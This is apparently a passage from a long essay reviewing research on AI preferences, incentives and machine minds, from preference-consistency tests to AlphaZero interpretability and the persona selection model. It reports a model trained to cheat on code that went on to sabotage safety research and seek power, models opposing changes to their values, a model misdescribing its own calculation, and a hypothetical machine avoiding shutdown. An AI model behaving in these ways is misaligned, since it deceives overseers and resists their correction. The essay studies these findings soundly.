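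These scores are compatible with cycle rates below 1%, because choice rates can dip along a sequence without producing a cycle. Suppose a model picks a good generator over a holiday 90% of the time, an excellent generator over the holiday 85% of the time, and the excellent generator over the good one 98% of the time. Its usual choices form a consistent ranking, with the excellent generator first and the holiday last, and utilities that reflect this ranking would predict all three. But the fall from 90% to 85% counts as a failure on the ladder. A cycle would appear only if the model usually preferred the holiday to the excellent generator.

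The score is also strict because a sequence fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a score of 74.3% would mean a dip at about one step in twenty, and 58.6% about one in twelve. The researchers used other measures to allow for this. On average, the closest sequence without dips fitted the real percentages very well. A step's position on its ladder also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models generally responded to improvements in the right direction, with frequent small lapses.

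Another weakness is that a flat sequence passes. A model that always prefers the end of a war to any generator will choose the generator 0% of the time at all seven steps, so its sequence never dips. That preference is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how the model ranks generators. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score with reasoning, had unusually flat sequences, with a reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also reduced the share of reliable trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the benefit of reasoning may come from firmer choices that no longer respond to the steps. Flat sequences can't explain why Mini did better than GPT-5.4, because Mini's choices responded to the steps more often.

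Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom, and suggested that models had learned contradictions from human writing on subjects people disagree about. This explanation may be true, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

### Preferences that do not work as incentives

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in seven language models. They first had each model choose between outcomes about countries, religions, animals and government policies, such as saving 1,000 people from a particular country or saving 60 giant pandas. They then fitted utilities to these choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9%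 for every model and subject.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. The model wrote one version of each piece for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which version was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

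The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Outcomes far apart in the ranking made no more difference than outcomes close together. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

The same judges could detect other differences in quality. When the prompt urged the model to make a strong effort, its piece beat the ordinary version 76.8% of the time. Telling the model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", produced a win rate of 61.2%. These results make it unlikely that the models were already producing their best work or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad.

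When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse pieces, which won 40.5% of the time against pieces written for no stated prize. So the models did not ignore what the sponsor would do, although they may have been responding to harmful content that developers had trained them to avoid.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that this method does not find desires that motivate models the way desires motivate animals. That seems right for these tasks, but a preference can show in choices as well as in effort. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, but she donates to the one she loves. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) that found roughly this pattern in models. Models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they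 did tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, preferences also affected which task a model took on.

All these findings could be true of a single mind. A film critic might rank 500 films with almost no contradictions. She might also think the director's cut of a film is better than the original, yet choose it slightly less often than the original when each is compared with an unrelated film. And she might write no better for a magazine that promised to restore her favourite film. Knowing more about cinema would probably make her ranking more consistent. It is much less clear that it would remove the small fluctuations in her judgement, and there is little reason to expect it to change what she works hard for.

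### Whether a consistent ranking amounts to a goal

Mazeika and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that AI systems are acquiring their own goals and values. Ajayi and colleagues reply that philosophers have often considered utility representations easy to construct, and cite Yoaav Isaacs (2014), who argues that one can always fit a utility function to a set of choices.

The reply is weaker here than against the coherence argument. Mazeika and colleagues, unlike Shah in his example of the twitching creature, fixed their list of outcomes beforehand and predicted choices they had not used in the fitting. A model could have failed this test, as the program that answered at random did.

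But a system can pass the test without wanting anything. A program that always picks whichever description comes first in alphabetical order would never produce a cycle, and a utility function could describe its choices perfectly. It would pick "A war begins" over "You receive a pet parrot" because A comes before Y. The program would fail the ladder test, since improving an outcome has no systematic effect on its place in the alphabet. The ladder test is therefore useful despite its strictness, because it checks whether choices depend on what the outcomes mean.

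More likely, capable models have learned how people generally value things. An auctioneer can price 500 pieces of furniture consistently without wanting any of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training text is the cause. If so, more capable models may have more coherent preferences for much the same reason that they know more chemistry, which is that they have learned the subject better.

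However, some of the rankings don't look like common opinion. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, which few writers would defend. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Counting cycles would not reveal this kind of inconsistency, because the conflict is between a model's choices and how it describes its values.

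It is also debatable whether a model with inconsistent preferences has made a mistake. A novelist isn't irrational just because her characters want different things. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. Their argument is about beliefs, but a similar distinction seems sensible for preferences.

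A model trained only to predict text has to continue the writing of people who disagree with one another, so it would predict badly if everything it wrote fitted one ranking. Ajayi and colleagues tested one such model, GLM-4.5 Base, and only 10.1% of its sequences were free of dips, compared with 79.5% for the version with further training when it answered without reasoning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers scored the base model from the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, which can reveal tiny dips that 20 separate answers would miss. Still, it suggests that much of the consistency may come from training a model to behave as one assistant instead of imitating many different writers.

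A better reason to hold such an assistant to norms of coherence is that, like Grace's assistant with the gym membership, it can waste its owner's money by contradicting itself, whether or not it has desires. Its job then requires coherence, just as a calculator's job requires it to give the same answer to the same problem each time.

If a model's ranking worked as a goal, one would expect the model to protect it, as Bostrom predicted capable agents would. Mazeika and colleagues had models rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to big reversals. But the models were again only answering questions, and the researchers say the results do not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. It would be stronger evidence if a model gave up something else it ranked highly to prevent such a change.

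## What human psychology can predict about the inside of a capable mind

A model that ranks 500 outcomes consistently may want some of them, or it may only have learned what people want. Its choices can't show which. We could guess from what we know about ourselves, and assume that a mind that chooses like a person also thinks and feels like one. We make this assumption about strangers all the time, and it is often right. Whether it also holds for an enhanced mind depends on why it holds for strangers.

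### How small a region humans occupy

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper on what he called the space of possible minds. Ball (2022) quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds* and reports that several leading AI researchers now say it had a catalytic effect. Sloman expected many separate divisions in this space, rather than a single boundary between things with minds and things without, or a smooth scale from simple to clever. He suggested describing each mind by what it can and can't do, including internal abilities such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem.

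On a map like this, minds can become more capable in different directions. A person with twice the usual memory and a machine that remembers everything but can't recognise a face lie in different directions from the ordinary human. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many, but the proof doesn't show which of them anyone is likely to build.

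In a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds with humans as a tiny dot. The dot lies inside a larger region of minds that might be much smarter than us but would still be people as we understand the word. Around that region is everything such minds might grow into, and the rest of the map contains even stranger minds. He compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, because it covers so much of this space.

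On his account, humans are so alike because we reproduce sexually. Suppose a mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand has all ten (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), and her children will rarely inherit the full set. So natural selection can hardly favour the ability until most of the genes are already common. This suggests that complicated brain machinery is nearly universal among humans, and that people differ mostly in smaller ways.

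That similarity makes empathy work. To predict whether a colleague will be angry, you imagine being in her place, and your brain reacts much as hers will. Yudkowsky warned that people use the same method on machines without noticing. His example was old magazine covers showing a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and forgot that the alien would have no reason to.

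The size of the space of possible minds is still a weak argument about any particular mind. Most possible books are gibberish, but nearly every book in a shop is readable, because people wrote it and chose to publish it. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the practical task was to choose a particular design, not to predict what an arbitrary one would do. But his argument does mean that anyone who expects a machine to become bored or resentful should be able to say what would have made it so.

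### States that nobody has experienced

Even someone planning to enhance herself may be unable to imagine the result. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (Lyreskog and McKeown, 2022) bases this claim on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, as when someone who has never seen colour sees red. Some change her preferences and her sense of who she is. Paul argues that having a child usually does both.

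Lyreskog and McKeown argue that a person can choose rationally by her own values only if she knows enough about the outcome and how she would value it. She can't know this about a transformative experience until she has had it, and some enhancements would be transformative. In some cases, it may therefore be impossible to choose enhancement rationally.

They compare the problem to a game show where a contestant has to pick the box with more money in it. One box is orange and fluffy and the other is purple and shiny, which doesn't help her choose. The host could tell her that the purple box always holds more. But nobody can give an equivalent hint to a person considering a radical enhancement if she needs to know what the enhanced state feels like.

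One reply is to treat the unknown value as another uncertain quantity. If reports from other parents suggest a 70% chance that a woman will value parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance that she will value it at −5, the expected utility of parenthood for her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. This seems a reasonable way to decide, but it depends on other people's reports, so it would help the thousandth person to undergo an enhancement much more than the first. It also doesn't settle whether she should use her present values or the ones she would have afterwards.

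The argument limits prediction less than it first seems to. A childless statistician can predict that new parents will sleep less and buy more children's shoes. Similarly, psychologists could test whether an augmented person still shows the certainty effect without knowing what it is like to be her. But they could not predict her behaviour by imagining themselves in her position, and they would most likely go wrong about what she would come to care about.

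### What a mind might inherit from a brain

Schneider (2015), in *Alien minds*, takes up an even harder case, the minds of intelligent aliens. She accepts that we risk "stupendous failures of the imagination" but thinks we can still say something concrete. She expects the most advanced civilisations to consist of artificial minds, and she singles out those that began as copies or adaptations of biological brains. A summary of her work on the blog Conscious Entities gives five expectations about such minds:

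- The brain of the species that created them will give some insight into how they think.
- They may recognise a thing as the same from any angle.
- Their thoughts will combine and nest, as phrases do in a sentence.
- They may have one or more global workspaces, which are central stores that share selected information with the rest of the mind.
- One can understand their thinking by dividing it into functions and studying how each works.

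The blog's writer remarks that a mind could hardly be very bright without the second and third. This seems right, so those two predictions barely depend on where the mind came from. A robot that recognised a chair only from the front could not work reliably around furniture, whoever built it. But the first prediction depends entirely on ancestry, and it weakens as engineers replace inherited parts. Schneider allows in her Nautilus essay, *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, that engineers may mix algorithms taken from the brain with others that are not based on it. She has also said that aliens' goals and ways of processing information could be vastly different from ours, according to Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They’ll Probably Be Robots*.

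Engineers also may not be able to recover the brain's algorithms at all. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that people use "reverse engineering" for two incompatible methods, one for analyzing engineered substances and another for analyzing computers, and that success with the first doesn't predict success with the second. If they are right, a machine that its makers call brain-inspired may have little in common with a brain. An emulation would avoid part of this problem, because its makers could copy the brain's structure without fully understanding it.

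Researchers built today's language models without first working out how the brain thinks. The models' networks use only a loose idea from biology, that many simple units can learn by adjusting the connections between them. Researchers can look inside these models, and inside programs that play games, to see which human-like features appear without being copied from a brain.

### Human chess concepts without human games

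DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was trained on no human games. It plays better than any person, so it is a good test of whether human chess concepts come from people or from the game itself.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in its neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves for the program to search. At each layer, the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z₁ to zₙ. The researchers tried to predict a human concept from a weighted sum of these numbers:

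concept ≈ w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b

A linear probe estimates a chess concept from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. A computer finds the weights that give the best estimates. The concept might be whether there is a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion, or how freely a side's pieces can move.

A probe could succeed just because the concept is easy to see on the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore applied probes to the raw board as well, and found that they could predict many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's internal numbers than from the board. So the network had computed something relevant to those concepts. Early in training, its evaluation of a position depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed very similarly.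 However, AlphaZero did not simply repeat the history of human chess.

The match with human concepts was incomplete. A probe also shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Someone might work out a patient's height from a doctor's notes even if height played no part in the diagnosis. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation. They also looked mostly for concepts people already had, so their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies outside those concepts.

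In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that human players lack. They used AlphaZero's network and its search to find directions in the network's internal numbers that correspond to plans lasting several moves. They kept a direction only if another AI system could learn to use it and it contained information from AlphaZero's games that was missing from the internal patterns produced by human games.

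The team then turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side.

Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts they found in AlphaZero often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. They suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero could apply any idea in any position. If so, AlphaZero differs from a grandmaster partly in which ideas it tends to apply to a given position.

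Four players are too few to show how easily people in general could learn this. The grandmasters might also have improved partly by getting used to the program's style. The method selected concepts that another learner could learn, so it would miss any that were too strange to teach.

Still, AlphaZero learned much of what human players know without human teachers, most likely because winning at chess requires keeping the king safe. Neither study looked for nerves or vanity in AlphaZero, and self-play gives it no obvious reason to have them.

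### A sum worked out one way and explained another

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components that are easier to interpret. One component might respond to numbers ending in 9. They then mapped which components influenced which in producing an answer. For many of the behaviours they studied, they also suppressed or boosted components in the original model to check that its behaviour changed as they had predicted from the map.

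To add 36 and 59, the model used two methods at once. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the estimate puts the sum from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had presumably learned how to explain addition from human writing, and learned how to add separately. So its explanation was evidence about the text it had read, not about how it had calculated the answer.

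People are not very good at explaining themselves either, so this does not by itself show how alien the model is. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. Still, human explanations and human thought come from the same kind of brain, so a psychologist has some idea of when to trust the explanations. A language model could give answers that sound perfectly human to a questionnaire about how it thinks, and we could learn almost nothing from them about what happens inside it.

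The method has serious limits. The substitute only approximates the original model, and the researchers estimated that they found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were among these successes. A short sum is much easier to trace than a long plan, so the study doesn't show whether a model describes its goals as unreliably as it describes how it adds.

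### A workspace that nobody designed

One of Schneider's five expectations has since been tested more directly. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and has a central hub with little capacity, which most of the brain's activity never enters. Whatever does enter the hub becomes available to all the specialised processes, so a person can talk about it, reason about it and use it to control what she does next.

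*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that a small, privileged part of a language model's internal activity plays a role comparable to the global workspace proposed for human minds. The Anthropic team calls this part the J-space. It holds information that the model can put into words, and it emerged during training without anyone designing it.

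If the finding holds up, it supports Schneider's prediction but weakens her reason for it, because the feature appeared in systems that were not derived from brains. Perhaps any mind with many specialised parts benefits from a place where they can share results. But language models learn from text by people who, if the theory is true, have workspaces, and the models may have picked up the structure by learning to write like them. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking for a workspace in a system that had never seen human text, such as AlphaZero.

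The comparison is also with a theory of the brain, and that theory may be wrong. The forum post *What Capable Agents Must Know* mentions recent results in *Nature* that supported neither global workspace theory nor its main rival. The resemblance concerns what information a system can report and use, so it doesn't show that a model has experiences or wants anything.

### Whether human text produces human motives

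The hardest disagreement is about motives. Language models not only do some of the same tasks as people but also learn from an enormous record of what people have said about their hopes, quarrels and regrets. Some researchers think this gives the models something like a human character, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree.

They compare a language model to an actor who learns to imitate every drunk in a bar without getting drunk. To predict what an angry person will write, a model has to know about anger, but it doesn't have to be angry. It may even need abilities that the writer lacked. A chemist can report the result of an experiment by copying it down, but a model predicting her report has to work out the result. So training on human text rewards a model for knowing about people, which many kinds of mind could do.

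In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against imagining an AI either as a human-like enemy that hates us or as a runaway lawnmower that follows its instructions too literally. They expect a new kind of entity that is indifferent to us and pursues odd goals nobody chose. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even an AI trained to sound like us would think very differently from us and have very different motives, unlike the modestly augmented humans Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

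The actor comparison shows that human behaviour doesn't require human motives. A sober actor playing a drunk still has ordinary human feelings, and we know this because actors are born and grow up like other people. For language models, the comparison leaves open whether they have human motives and, if not, what they have instead.

In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a more human-like picture called the persona selection model. On this view, a model first learns to play a huge range of characters by predicting text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. People who use the model are talking to that character. One can therefore predict what the assistant will do by asking what sort of person would behave as it has.

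Some surprising training results support this. When developers trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to sabotage safety research and express a wish for power. No simple rule about programming connects these behaviours, but they are all signs of a bad character. When developers explicitly asked the model to cheat, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because cheating on request isn't a sign of bad character. The researchers compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who plays a bully in a school play.

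In a January 2026 essay that drew on similar ideas, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the argument that because power is useful for most goals, a capable AI will inevitably seek it. In his view, this argument treats a model as having one coherent goal, whereas real models are psychologically more complex and inherit many human-like motives from their training text. He still worried that a model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it has read, or reason from a moral idea to the conclusion that killing is justified, as people occasionally do.

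The persona selection model makes testable predictions and explains the cheating results well. But it mainly describes which character an AI plays. Its proponents are unsure how much of the AI's behaviour the character explains, and whether anything behind the character has aims of its own. They are also unsure whether the model will still hold as developers do more training that rewards results. A system trained mostly to get results may have less and less in common with the characters it started from.

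Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't write better when better writing would lead to an outcome they prefer. This is weak evidence against human-like motives, since most people would try harder if a thousand lives depended on what they wrote.

### Why most people are not ruthless

Human motives may also depend on a more specific mechanism than being raised among humans. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, argued in 2025 that people have an innate drive he calls approval reward. People find it rewarding when someone they admire approves of them, and also when they only imagine that approval. This makes them take pride in being honest or kind even when nobody is watching.

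A simplified formula shows what difference this could make. Suppose a person values an act at:

value = gain + w × approval

An employee could gain 10 by taking credit for a colleague's work. The people she admires would disapprove, which counts as −6 multiplied by w, the weight she gives their disapproval. If w is 2, the act is worth 10 − 12 = −2 to her and she won't do it. If w is 0, it is worth 10 and she will do it, provided she expects to get away with it.

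Byrnes thinks that brains learn mainly from reward and plan ahead, and that capable AI systems that work the same way would have no drive for approval unless engineers put one in. Without it, he thinks, they would pursue their goals with a ruthlessness that we rarely see in people and tend to regard as a disorder. He makes a partial exception for current language models, which learn much of their behaviour by imitating people who do have this drive.

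His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and a machine could learn to value good conduct in other ways. But the account helps to separate ruthlessness from coherence, which discussions of rational machines often link. Caring about approval makes someone less ruthless without making her preferences less coherent. The employee with a w of 2 can satisfy all four axioms just as well as the employee with a w of 0.

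However, this drive may make her goals less stable. If she moves to a firm where the people she admires approve of underhanded dealing, the approval term might change from −6 to +3, and taking the credit would then be worth 16. People often change their ambitions when they change friends. If Byrnes is right, an artificial mind could have more coherent goals than we do, partly because it lacks this drive, which also helps us get along with each other.

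### Which inferences are safer

The evidence so far suggests that we should ask why humans have a trait before expecting to find it in another mind. If the trait helps with a task the other mind also has to do, we can reasonably guess that it will have something similar. AlphaZero needed some grasp of king safety, and a robot that handles furniture needs to recognise a chair from behind. Minds can also share limits, as Griffiths argued with his example of a space probe. But the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers suggests that the shortcuts these limits produce may differ from ours.

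Inferring one ability from another is riskier. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a short intelligence test can predict so much about a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that this pattern doesn't hold for AI, so an excellent IQ score doesn't justify assuming that a system has broad abilities, and a silly mistake doesn't show that it lacks them. The same caution should apply to rationality. A person who never contradicts herself about money probably reasons fairly well about other things too, but an equally consistent artificial mind might not.

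Inferences about feelings and motives are weaker still, unless the mind began as a human brain. Hunger, shame and affection come from particular mechanisms that evolved to suit our ancestors' way of life, and a mind can be good at chess or chemistry without them. Training on human text may reproduce some of their effects on behaviour. Researchers have to measure in each system how strong these effects are and whether they would survive much more training of other kinds.

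People who attribute a human motive to a machine can also predict its behaviour correctly for the wrong reason. Most people avoid death because they are afraid of it. A machine might avoid being switched off only because being off would stop it calculating the digits of pi. As long as nothing else can do the calculation, someone who assumes the machine is afraid will predict its behaviour quite well. But if its owners offer to replace it with a faster machine that has the same goal, it might help them install the replacement, where a frightened person would resist.
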